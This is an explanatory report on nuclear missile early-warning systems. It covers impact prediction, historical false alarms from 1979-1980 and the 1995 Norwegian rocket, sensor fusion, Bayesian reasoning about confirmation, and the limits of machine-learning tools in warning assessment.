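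If the software overestimates the speed by 1 m/s, it places the impact about 6 km too far away. An error of 1 percent, or 72 m/s, moves the impact by more than 400 km, enough to confuse a missile field with a distant city. The effect grows with speed:

| Burnout speed (at 22.5 degrees) | Range | Shift in impact for each 1 m/s of error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km/s | 1,470 km | 0.9 km |
| 5 km/s | 2,690 km | 1.6 km |
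| 6 km/s | 4,850 km | 2.9 km |
| 7 km/s | 8,870 km | 5.4 km |
| 7.2 km/s | 10,010 km | 6.0 km |

Errors in the climb angle matter much less here. At this speed, a climb angle of 22.5 degrees gives the longest range, and near that angle a one-degree error changes the range by less than 10 km. But a one-degree error in the compass heading moves the impact point about 110 km to one side.

The table also shows why estimates made during the burn are so unstable. If the missile gains 50 m/s every second near the end of the burn, roughly five times the acceleration of gravity, it goes from 6 to 7.2 km/s in 24 seconds. In that time, the point where it would land if the motor stopped moves more than 5,000 km. According to Forden and colleagues, a DSP satellite swept its sensor across the Earth once every 10 seconds. The calculated impact point could therefore move about 2,600 km between the last two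 sweeps before burnout, and after burnout the satellite would have no hot exhaust to measure.

Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by giving the software the burn times of known missiles. The prediction then depends on identifying the missile correctly and on its motor running for the usual time. A new missile, or an old one whose motor stops early, would make the prediction wrong.

A satellite launcher passes through the same speeds on its way up, so for part of the climb the software would calculate an impact point for it too. The launcher's path stops leading back to the ground only near the end, when the launcher is flying almost level and Q is close to 1.

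### An object off Oregon, October 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, and connected him to a threat assessment conference. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, had reported a submarine-launched missile and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles (about 280 km) off the Oregon coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

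Under the rules, the duty officer should have opened a higher-level call that included Brzezinski, the defense secretary and General Jones. He considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Waiting for the impact time conclusively tests a prediction, but it would not have helped anyone decide how to respond if the missile had been real.

Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to a rocket body in low orbit that was close to falling back to Earth, which led the radar to report a false launch and impact. Such a mistake is plausible because software that ignores air resistance would fit part of an ellipse around the Earth's centre to the falling object's path. An ellipse that meets the ground ahead of the object also meets it behind, so the software would calculate a launch point even though the object had not just been launched.

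The investigators were less sure at first. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that they had found no malfunction and that a decaying Soviet space object now looked less likely to be the cause. He added that the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from submarine missiles, and that the cause might remain unknown. The senators' explanation is probably better because it followed another year of investigation, but they do not say how the cause was established. The Mount Hebo radar, nicknamed the "Fuzzy-7", was an old model that the Air Force was about to replace with PAVE PAWS.

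Odom also mentioned an alarm a few weeks earlier, when the PARCS radar reported a track with "high confidence". The track was accurate, but the object was again a piece of space debris. A confidence rating can be right about an object's path without indicating whether the object is a weapon. An officer who hears only "high confidence" during a four-minute call can easily assume it applies to both.

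### A fan over North America, March 1980

The Soviet training launch of March 1980 involved real missiles, but the initial estimate of the area they threatened was wrong. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, explains that launches from the Kuril Islands site were not unusual, but that the predicted impact area for one track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre opened a threat assessment conference at 21:32 Washington time on 14 March. They ended it five minutes later, when the data placed the impacts in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. Odom refers to two missiles, whereas Hart and Goldwater count four.

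Kamchatka lies north-east of the Kurils, and a missile bound for Alaska would also head north-east. Burnout speed matters most for telling the two apart, but observers cannot measure it early in the flight. This uncertainty explains why the fan was wide, but not why it reached Oregon, about 6,000 km away. The senators identify the missiles as SS-N-6s, whose range is usually given as no more than about 3,000 km. Either the software did not limit the fan to an SS-N-6's range, or it had calculated the track badly. Odom's reference to "anomalies" in the computer displays fits both explanations.

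Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 21:30, two minutes before the conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll as the conference opened. Odom thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference, but after listening to the call, he considered it prudent. Holding it did little harm because the fan shrank within minutes. If the same data had arrived during a crisis, the Soviet Union might also have noticed the American preparations and had to interpret them.

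### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 km. A Russian early warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the system apparently generated an alarm.

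Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar's horizon but coasted up into view, where it trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then matched a Trident's speed and altitude during its second-stage burn, and the rocket ejected its nose cone at a similar point. Forden and colleagues think Russian software was almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm on such a pattern, although Russia has never released the official details.

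Although the rocket was flying away from Russia, its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. A Trident missile there could have set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Even a correct prediction that the rocket would land away from Russia could not rule out this danger, because a warhead meant to explode in space never reaches the predicted impact area.

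Norway had announced the launch in advance. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the most likely explanation is that the notice did not reach the radar operators. The Nuclear Museum counts 607 earlier Norwegian research launches, but this rocket was much larger than the earlier ones, so experience with them was a poor guide.

The danger of the incident depended largely on what happened in Moscow. According to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, President Boris Yeltsin claimed the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket "from beginning to end" with his generals. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Strategic Command and Control* treats the activation as fact and adds that for a few minutes the Russians believed a submarine missile was heading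 towards them. Podvig doubts both the briefcase story and the danger. No disinterested, knowledgeable source has confirmed the activation, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day after the launch.

Podvig also argues that even a genuine activation could have led at most to a preliminary command, which lets a launch order pass through the system but does not order a launch. The leadership would then normally have waited for confirmation of an attack, typically nuclear explosions on Russian soil. There is no account of anyone issuing the preliminary command.

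Podvig had co-written the more alarming article of 2000, which counts the incident among those that nearly triggered nuclear war. Even that article notes that Russian satellites watching the American missile fields could see that no missiles had left them. Its strongest reason for concern is that Russia could not check for Tridents in the same way. A Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than 10 minutes after radar detected it, and Russian leaders reportedly followed the Black Brant for roughly 10 minutes before ending the alert.

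Podvig has the better case on the risk of a Russian launch that morning, because Yeltsin's story has little support and the known procedure required several more steps before a launch. The Russian military concluded that its system had worked, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*. That is true of the outcome but less true of the radar software, which had apparently reported a research rocket up the chain of command as a possible attack.

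### Vehicles that do not follow a ballistic path

The range formula fails for a hypersonic glide vehicle. A rocket launches it like any other warhead, but it then descends into the upper atmosphere and uses aerodynamic lift to glide and turn, so its speed and direction at burnout don't determine where it will land.

A glider that can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², one fifth of the acceleration of gravity, could move 90 km off its expected path in 5 minutes, 360 km in 10 and about 800 km in 15. The distance grows with the square of the time. These figures are illustrative, but measuring the vehicle's present speed more accurately would not reduce them, because they come from turns it has not yet made. The predicted impact area for a glider can therefore never be smaller than the region it can still reach, whereas each new observation of a ballistic warhead shrinks its predicted impact area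 towards a point.

Software built for ballistic missiles may not show how uncertain a glider's impact point is. It might display a small impact area that keeps moving, or treat a real turn as a measurement error. It might also lose the glider and start a second track, so that one weapon appears as two. Engineers can run several models of motion side by side and favour the one that best fits the data, but a glider that has not yet turned may still look much like a vehicle that will never turn.

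Ground radar also detects a glider late because it flies low. A warhead at an altitude of 1,200 km rises above a radar's horizon about 3,600 km away, while a glider at 50 km does so about 800 km away. At 5 km/s, the glider would cover that distance in less than three minutes. Radar confirmation, which distinguished a false prediction from a true one in October 1979, would then come too late for most decisions.

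Satellites can watch from above instead, although a glider is fainter than the rocket that launched it. The Cipher Brief has described a $35 billion American plan to track hypersonic missiles from space. Faster software would also help, but a glider at 5 km/s travels 25 km in the five seconds that the Defense Innovation Unit has set as its target for alerts. With better sensors and faster processing, officers could learn promptly that a glider has turned, but until late in its flight the software may be able to narrow the target only to an area that includes a missile field, a conventional air base and a capital city.

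## Combining several sensors into one assessment

The officers who discussed the object off Oregon in October 1979 had a track from one radar and nothing to confirm it. Hart and Goldwater call the comparison of satellite and radar data a fundamental feature of the American warning system, and software now does much of the comparing. Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into a single track or assessment. The software has to determine whether two sensors have detected the same object before it can check whether they agree.

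### Matching a heat signal with a radar track

Radar often detects a missile several minutes after its motor has stopped and the satellite has lost it. To compare the two sets of measurements, software converts both to the same clock and coordinates and extrapolates the satellite's track to the time of the radar measurement. It then compares the gap between the predicted and measured positions with the errors it expects:

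d = gap / √(σₛ² + σᵣ²)

Here σₛ is the typical error of the position predicted from the satellite data, and σᵣ is the typical error of the radar. If d is below a set limit, called a gate, the software treats the two reports as describing the same object.

Suppose σₛ is 20 km, σᵣ is 1 km and the radar finds an object 30 km from the predicted position. Then d is 1.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gate of 2.6 accepts about 99 percent of correct matches and extends 52 km to either side of the prediction. (These numbers are invented, and real software works in three dimensions and also compares speeds.)

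The radar may also find something unrelated inside the gate. According to Space Operations Command's *HQ Space Delta 4* (2022), a directive for the unit that runs the American warning sensors, the radars can track thousands of ballistic and orbiting objects. Software can exclude those it recognises from a catalogue. But if ten unidentified objects are scattered evenly over the area the radar covers, and the gate takes up one ten-thousandth of that area, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them lies inside it. If one does, the software would treat a false heat signal as confirmed. A narrower gate makes this less likely but rejects more correct matches.

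When many missiles are in the air, several tracks can fall inside the same gate. The software then compares the possible pairings and usually picks the one with the smallest total mismatch. It can count one missile twice if it fails to pair two reports of it, or count two missiles as one if it merges their tracks.

Sending data over more than one link can also create duplicates. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Sensor sites sent each message over a fast link and again over a slower one that was more likely to survive an attack. A processor at the correlation centre had to delete the second copy. Because that copy added no evidence, counting both would have made the software's confidence estimate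 too high.

The next step is to turn the matched tracks into a statement of confidence that an attack is under way. Software could apply a fixed rule, such as "medium" for one type of sensor and "high" for two, or it could calculate a probability. In the American system, people appear to make the final assessment. Sankaran (2019) describes in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* how NORAD assesses the satellite and radar data in light of current intelligence before passing the result upwards. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) report in *Prove It Before You Use It* that a warning of "medium or high confidence" goes to the White House, but they do not say what probability either label stands for.

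### Whether one sensor is enough

Dual phenomenology means confirming a launch with two types of sensor that rely on different physics. Saltini and colleagues state that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. This seems to contradict Hart and Goldwater, who describe satellites alone starting an evaluation. In October 1979, a single radar triggered a threat assessment conference.

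The two accounts use different meanings of "alert". The STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyses separates three steps:

- Detection picks out a possible launch from background noise and known satellites.
- Discrimination determines whether the launch threatens the United States or its interests.
- Notification sends the results to command centres.

A sensor site could notify the command centres of anything that resembled a launch, without waiting for another sensor. But according to Space Operations Command, neither satellite nor radar data "can, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning", meaning warning of an attack already in progress. One sensor can therefore start an evaluation and bring senior officers into a call, but an unambiguous warning requires two. Saltini and colleagues are right only if "alert" means the confirmed warning rather than the first report.

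These sources describe no rule against officers telling the president about an unconfirmed warning. Such a ban would be dangerous in a real attack, because satellites may detect an intercontinental missile about 12 minutes before radar does. An attacker could also prevent confirmation by disabling the radars.

The satellites and the radars may not both cover every launch area. The 2011 instruction rates them separately, and each type is "green" if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area. If the satellites missed one quarter of the area and the radars missed a different quarter, both would be green, but only half of the area would have dual coverage.

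The military uses a looser standard for shorter-range missiles aimed at its forces overseas. Commanders there have so little time that they chose what the instruction calls "assured" warning, accepting more false reports for the sake of speed. Because the same satellites supply both kinds of warning, a detection can reach an overseas headquarters as a missile warning at a point when NORAD would still be looking for confirmation.

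### What a confirmation is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a second sensor should change the estimated chance of an attack. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds of attack after confirmation = odds before × (chance of confirmation in an attack ÷ chance of confirmation in a false alert)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The following inputs are illustrative:

- Satellites produce 98 false first alerts a year. This is the average rate of American conferences on possible threats in 1979 and early 1980, although radar caused at least one of those.
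- One attack occurs every 1,000 years, and the satellites always detect it.
- Radar confirms 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 false alert in 1,000.

When the first alert arrives, the odds of an attack are 0.001 to 98, or about 1 to 98,000. This base rate is low because attacks are much rarer than false alerts. If radar confirms the alert, the odds are multiplied by 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990 and become about 1 to 99, which is a probability of about 1 percent.

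Counting events gives the same answer. The radar wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 false alerts, so with 98 false alerts a year, it confirms one about every ten years. That amounts to about a hundred confirmed false alerts for each real attack. An officer might mistake the 1-in-1,000 rate for the share of confirmed alerts that are false, and conclude that a confirmed alert is 99.9 percent certain to be real.

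This calculation assumes that the cause of a false satellite alert has no effect on the radar. Suppose instead that one false alert in ten has a cause that also triggers the radar. The chance that radar confirms a false alert becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 10 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 990 to 9.8, and the probability of an attack after confirmation falls to 0.01 percent.

| False alerts with a shared cause | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack after confirmation | False confirmations |
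|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 1% | One in 10 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 495 | 0.5% | One in 5 years |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 0.09% | About one a year |
| 1 in 10 | 9.8 | 0.01% | About ten a year |

The bottom row's rate of ten false confirmations a year is probably too high for the American system of 1979 and 1980. It would have meant about 15 in the 18 months the senators examined, but there were only four threat assessment conferences.

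Adding sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. An alert from a third independent sensor as good as the radar would raise the estimated probability of an attack from 1 percent to 91 percent. But if one false alert in ten has a cause that triggers every sensor, agreement from the added sensors can never multiply the odds of an attack by more than ten, however many there are.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack. One attack in 1,000 years is a chance of 1 in 365,000 on any given day. If leaders in a crisis put the chance at 1 in 1,000 for that day, the probability of an attack after a confirmed alert is 79 percent with independent sensors, but 3.5 percent if one false alert in ten has a shared cause. Leaders who did not know about the shared cause would wrongly believe that an attack was likely.

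Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a much fuller model of the risk that the United States or Russia starts a nuclear war in response to a false alarm. They used fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an outcome) and Poisson processes, which describe events that occur at random at a known average rate. According to RAND, a US research organisation, the United States does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk. There are therefore no official figures to replace the illustrative ones.

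### Causes that affect both sensors

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Combining sensors that rely on different physics prevents many such failures. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket's exhaust to a satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo that moves like a missile. Similarly, the radar echoes from the Moon that caused a false alarm at Thule in 1960 would not have triggered a launch report from an infrared satellite.

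Dual phenomenology, the practice of checking a warning with two sensors that work on different physical principles, protects best against false alarms caused by things other than rockets. A harmless rocket can mislead both an infrared satellite and a radar, because it has a hot exhaust and a solid body. If an infrared satellite had been watching Norway in January 1995, it would have confirmed the launch that the Russian radar reported, but their agreement would not have shown whether the launch was an attack.

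Other shared causes lie in the equipment behind the sensors. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) describes a backup control station for the warning satellites that has the same hardware and software as the main station. The backup can take over after a fire or a power cut, but it would probably have the same programming errors as the main station. The satellites and the radars also use the same types of protected satellite terminals, according to the command's directive for Delta 4.

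A communications fault is more likely to delay or delete data than to produce a matching pair of false reports, although a fault in NORAD's equipment did produce false reports in June 1980. A mistake in the fusion software could do more damage because it would affect data from both types of sensor. For example, if the software used the wrong time for the satellite data, it could reject a correct match or pair a heat signal with an unrelated object.

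The regional warning network, which alerts forces overseas, is officially separate from the strategic one, ITW/AA, but the main satellite control station serves both. Hayes argues that a fault in a shared part could affect both networks, and that an error during a regional conflict could spread through a centralised system within minutes. His evidence is a partly redacted 2011 instruction, which may have been superseded. It documents the shared equipment but not an error that spread in this way.

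Sensors can also lose some of their independence when one directs another. A satellite track can direct a radar to search a particular area, which saves time and helps it find a faint missile. If the radar also accepts weaker echoes in that area, a false satellite alert makes it more likely to mistake noise there for a missile. The chance of a false confirmation would then be higher than tests of the radar alone had shown.

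### Deliberate corruption of warning data

An intruder who altered warning data could deliberately create a shared cause of error. Falcone and colleagues distinguish between hiding real missiles and creating false signs of missiles. They think a major nuclear power would be more likely to hide missiles, to give its victim less time to respond, while a terrorist group or a weaker state would be more likely to fake them, perhaps to provoke a war between others. They also warn that an adversary could tamper with hardware or software before the military installs it, so cutting a system off from outside networks would not fully protect it.

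The calculation with Bayes' rule no longer works if an intruder causes the false reports. It uses a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false confirmation, which applies to accidents, but an intruder would try to make the false reports agree. Falcone and colleagues concede that a convincing false signal across several systems would be a weakness even for the more cautious launch policy they propose. Their article gives no example of an intruder producing such a signal in a nuclear warning system.

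The best protection against an intruder is to keep the sensors' data separate for as long as possible. The intruder would then have to corrupt several systems so that their data agree, and officers could compare the original reports. If all the data pass through one fusion program, corrupting that program may be enough.

### What machine learning might add

Saltini and colleagues expect AI-based sensor fusion to reduce false positives, but the technical paper they cite for it is about fault warnings in electricity grid equipment. That paper may show that the method works, but nuclear attacks, unlike power equipment failures, are too rare to provide examples. Sankaran, by contrast, thinks AI might bring only small improvements in speed and quality, because the American system already processes data quickly and well.

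Combining the original data from several sensors could reduce both misses and false positives, because signals too weak for any one sensor to report can together be strong evidence. Suppose a missile is 20 times as likely as the background to produce a faint heat signal, and also 20 times as likely to produce a faint radar echo. If the two signals are independent, a missile is 400 times as likely as the background to produce both. Software can use such weak signals only if it receives the original data from both sensors, not just the reports above each sensor's threshold.

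A single model trained on data from two sensors may give too much weight to their agreement. In records of past events, real launches would often appear on both sensors, while most false alerts would appear on only one. The model could learn that agreement always means a launch, because its training data would include very few false alerts in which a shared cause triggered both sensors. It would then be most confident about alerts that appear on both sensors, where it had the least data for telling false alerts from real launches.

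Testing would take a long time to reveal this. As with the false-track filter, showing an error rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 cases without an error, which would take about 31 years at 98 false alerts a year. Simulation would be faster, but only for shared causes that engineers already know about.

A fused score is also hard for an officer to check. A score of 0.97 could mean that both sensors strongly indicate a missile, or that the satellite data are so strong that the radar data did not affect the score. Falcone and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional sergeant in 2028. He used to check each warning against the original sensor data, but new software no longer lets him see those data, and he has less than two minutes to report.

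Engineers could make the score easier to check by displaying each sensor's result beside it. The software could also recalculate the score without the radar data. If the score stays at 0.97, the radar has contributed nothing, and the officer should not treat the warning as confirmed. This requires the software to keep the sensors' contributions separate, which may reduce the advantage of learning from all the data at once.

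### Software that argues an alarm is false

Sankaran proposes using AI to look for evidence that an attack is not happening. Engineers would train the software on past false alerts, and during an alarm it would test the warning from several angles, including some beyond the technical data. He reasons that people such as Petrov prevented disaster by offering another explanation when the technology indicated an attack. Software could look for such explanations faster and without relying on a "gut feeling".

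Too few serious false alarms have occurred to train such software well. The best-known ones were caused by the Moon, sunlight on clouds, a decaying rocket body and a research rocket, which have little in common. Software trained on every false alarm before September 1983 would have had no example of the sunlight that caused the Soviet satellite system's false alarm that month. The Space Force records thousands of minor false tracks, which would provide more data, but existing procedures already catch most of them.

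A conventional program could do much of the useful checking without machine learning. It could calculate whether the Sun, the clouds and the satellite were aligned, look up announced rocket launches, compare the track with the catalogue of space objects, and report recent equipment faults. If it gave a specific reason, such as "announced research launch from this site at this time", an officer could verify it. These checks would also add information from outside the sensors, whereas a second AI model that only reprocessed the fused data might repeat the first model's mistakes.

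The program would affect decisions even when it found no innocent explanation for an alarm. Suppose it finds one for 90 percent of false alarms and wrongly finds one for 5 percent of real attacks. If it finds none, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5. In the earlier example with independent sensors, the probability would go from 1 percent to almost 9 percent. So a program designed to encourage restraint would make an attack seem more likely whenever it failed to explain an alarm, even if the alarm had an innocent cause nobody had thought of.

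It could also help an attacker, who might time a strike to coincide with an announced test or a known sensor problem. For both reasons, the program should report which explanations it has checked and leave the final assessment to people. Sankaran's article is a proposal and does not describe a working version or a trial.

### Russian and Chinese sensors

Russia has infrared satellites and ground radars. According to Forden and colleagues, in 1995 the satellites could watch for launches from the American missile fields but not for Trident launches from the oceans. Russia could therefore hope to confirm a land-based missile attack with both types of sensor, but a submarine attack might appear only on radar. In 2015, Russia began launching a new generation of warning satellites called Tundra. Outside observers can track their orbits but cannot tell from these whether the satellites' sensors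 work or how software combines their data with radar data.

There is less public information about China. Saltini and colleagues cover its simpler arrangements in one sentence, based on a general survey from 2019, and suggest that China can introduce modern technology faster. US defence officials say China has large ground radars and a few infrared warning satellites, and President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system. None of these sources shows which launch areas China can watch with both radar and infrared satellites.

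| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Several generations since 1971 | Yes; the number working is uncertain | A few, according to US officials |
| Ground radars | Seven in 2022 | Yes | Yes, according to US officials |
| Published requirement for two sensor types | Yes, for unambiguous warning | Not known in detail | Not known |
| Public evidence of machine learning in fusion | No confirmed operational use | None reliable | None reliable |

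A state with only one type of sensor watching a launch area must either act on an unconfirmed warning or wait for better evidence. According to Podvig, Russian leaders would normally wait for nuclear explosions, which would confirm an attack independently of satellites and radars. No comparable account of Chinese procedure is available, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese commander would wait for a second sensor, an explosion, or neither.

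## Passing the assessment to command posts: the false alerts of 1979 and 1980

After NORAD's computers had analysed a warning, other equipment turned the result into a message, sent it to the other three command posts and displayed it there. This step involves no judgement about missiles, but an error in it can cause screens to show an attack that no sensor has detected. This happened at American command posts on four days between November 1979 and June 1980.

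NORAD processed and sent its warnings with a computer system called 427M. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in the system. One segment processed missile warnings, and another tracked objects in space. A third, the communication segment, formatted and routed every message that entered or left, and GAO considered it the most critical. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use the military's standard command computers, whose software was not designed for real-time work. NORAD had to postpone 49 missile warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity.

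### A test on the live system, 9 November 1979

In November 1979 NORAD was testing new attack warning software. The U.S. Space Force describes the planned test as a simulation of World War III on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. On 9 November the simulated attack reached the live side of the system for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The software then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. An official report published by the National Security Archive notes that the designers had intended the software to pass on warnings this way.

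The screens showed 1,400 missiles in a pattern that Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes as unmistakably that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same pattern appeared at several command posts, so it did not look like a local fault.

NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten fighters took off. So did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, although neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board. Officers checked the raw sensor data and found no launches. Eight minutes after the test data appeared, NORAD declared itself confident that no attack was under way. (A headline on the National Security Archive's website gives the opposite conclusion, but NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought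 the warning very probably false almost from the start.)

Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the computer by mistake. Robert Gates, a White House official at the time and later defense secretary, repeated the story in his memoirs. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that story a distortion. The simulated attack belonged to software that NORAD was testing on the 427M computers, and it somehow passed into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he still could not tell the Air Force chief of staff whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

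The correction changes the remedy. Better training might have been enough if one person had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD was testing software on the system that issued real warnings. It knew this was a problem and had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. Travaglini (2023), in an engineering talk, dates a request for a separate development system to 1974 and explains that the work went into a partitioned section of the 427M network instead.

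Test data was mistaken for real data on other occasions too. A declassified memo in the National Security Archive's collection describes a PAVE PAWS radar computer that identified a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. In another case, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly, and the station sent test data as real. Staff recognised both errors quickly, and neither went beyond a missile display conference.

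### Twos in place of zeros, May and June 1980

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts, even when there was nothing to report, so that they could tell whether the line was working. The Bomb Alarm System had used one tone when there was nothing to report and another for an explosion, but NORAD's routine message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A single wrong character could therefore make the routine message report an attack.

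The wrong characters came from a multiplexer, a small computer that prepared NORAD's data for transmission. Investigators concluded that a faulty 46-cent chip in it was randomly replacing some zeros with 2s, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. In common computer codes, 0 and 2 differ by a single binary digit, so one small fault could plausibly cause this.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, explains why NORAD did not notice the false missiles. NORAD's own screen received the data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, so the missiles never appeared there. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending, so if an officer at SAC had reported 200 missiles, NORAD could not have seen the message the officer was describing.

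On 28 May the fault lasted six seconds. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 9,000. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

The alarm of 3 June began at about 2:26 in the morning, Washington time, and lasted much longer. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper that NORAD staff wrote the following month, gives a chronology. Combined with Brown's memo and Hart and Goldwater's report, it yields this sequence:

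| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference; soon afterwards, the screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have already landed |
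| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD about the first display and learned that NORAD had no sign of any launch. The crews went to their aircraft anyway, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of an attack. When the screen cleared, SAC told them to shut down the engines but stay on board.

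According to Hart and Goldwater, everyone on the missile display conference was convinced that the data were wrong, and the duty officer called the more senior threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat. But calling that conference also set off protective measures. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off even though officers had already judged the warning false, and it stayed in the air for several hours, the most visible military reaction to the alarm.

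This may also have been the night of the best-known telephone call of the period. In Gates's account, Colonel Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. He called a third time, just before Brzezinski was due to telephone the president, to say it was a false alarm. Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because the hour and the numbers are close to those of the June alarm. Odom also wrote that he listened to the 3 June conference call and found it "eerie". Gates, who was retelling Brzezinski's story, may have combined the two incidents.

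### How the staff recognised the error

Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. They gave three reasons:

- No sensor had detected any missiles.
- The numbers on the screens did not follow a pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving very different numbers.

According to Brown, duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the direct sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's results, which gave them an independent check. The other two reasons to doubt the alarm depended on how badly the chip had failed. The reported count rose from two missiles to 200 and then 2,020, which made no military sense, and nobody could believe that 220 missiles had landed when no explosions had followed. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*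 reports that many officers took the June alarm less seriously than the one in November.

After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to detect a repeat of the error. It also ran its computers in the same configuration as on that night, hoping to reproduce and trace the fault. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. The new program did not identify the error immediately.

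SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines within about two minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June. This time the Pentagon held only a missile display conference, which ended four minutes after the first false display. SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes, partly because false numbers kept arriving. Its officers had seen the same fault three days earlier, but their rule required them to act on the display even when they had reason to distrust it.

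The evidence that the chip caused the alerts was good but not conclusive. All three alerts occurred with the same computer configuration, and random 2s would account for most of the false missile counts. They would not account for the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the 6 reported on 6 June, and neither Brown nor the senators explain those. Four laboratory or engineering analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the circuit to fail again under test.

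GAO instead attributed the false alerts to the lack of adequate software checks on outgoing messages. This diagnosis is more useful because a system with 84 computers will always contain some part that is about to fail, and a check on the finished message can catch the error whichever part caused it.

### The repairs

NORAD added error-checking codes to its messages. The sender calculates a short check number from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. For example, the check number could be the remainder after dividing the missile count by 97. A count of 0 then has a check number of 0. If a fault changes the count to 200, the receiver calculates 6, which does not match the attached 0, and rejects the message. An error gets through only if it changes the count by a multiple of 97. NORAD adopted a cyclic redundancy check, which applies a similar division to the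 binary digits of the message.

An error-checking code can catch a fault only if the sender calculates it before the data reach the part that fails. If the multiplexer had inserted a 2 and then calculated the code, the false message would have carried a valid code. NORAD also added programs that traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input.

Several other changes followed:

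- **Message format:** the routine message now reported only the condition of the line and had no space for numbers of missiles.
- **Outgoing display:** NORAD's command post could see what it was sending, and an alarm sounded if a message contained an attack. NORAD's commander now had to release every warning message.
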